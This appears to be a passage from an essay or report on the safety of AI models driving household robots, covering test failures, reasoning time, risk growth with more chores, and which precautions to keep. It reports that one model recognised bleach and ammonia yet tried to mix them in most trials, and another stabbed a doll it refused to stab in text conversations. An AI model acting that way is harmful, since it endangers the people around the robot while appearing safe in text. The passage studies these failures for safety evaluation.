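Some failures had little to do with recognition. Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll in three trials and stabbed it anyway. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, but the model had refused to do it in every text conversation where it had the same list of objects. More intelligence alone might not close this gap, but further safety training on robots might.

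More reasoning can also take more time. In one simulated test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72.7% of runs at medium reasoning effort and 74.5% at extra-high effort, which took 2.6 times as long. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore argues that robots need models that decide better within a fixed deadline. Even an instant decision would not help if the robot has lost power, or if nothing in view shows that a folded cloth still has paint inside.

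People will also give better robots more to do. If a new model halves the chance of harm per chore and a family gives it three times as many chores, the family's total risk rises by half. The added chores may also be riskier, such as carrying boiling water, which people would be unlikely to trust to a clumsy robot. Tsai and colleagues similarly warn that greater capability can take a robot into more hazardous situations without evidence that its protection extends to them.

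Better reasoning should let makers relax some precautions. A model that reliably distinguishes a bath mat from a sleeping cat can ask fewer questions and make fewer needless stops. A maker could test this by comparing two versions of the model on the same robot and hazards, then removing only the precautions that no longer make a difference. The stop button and force limits should be the last to be removed, because they are meant for when the reasoning fails.
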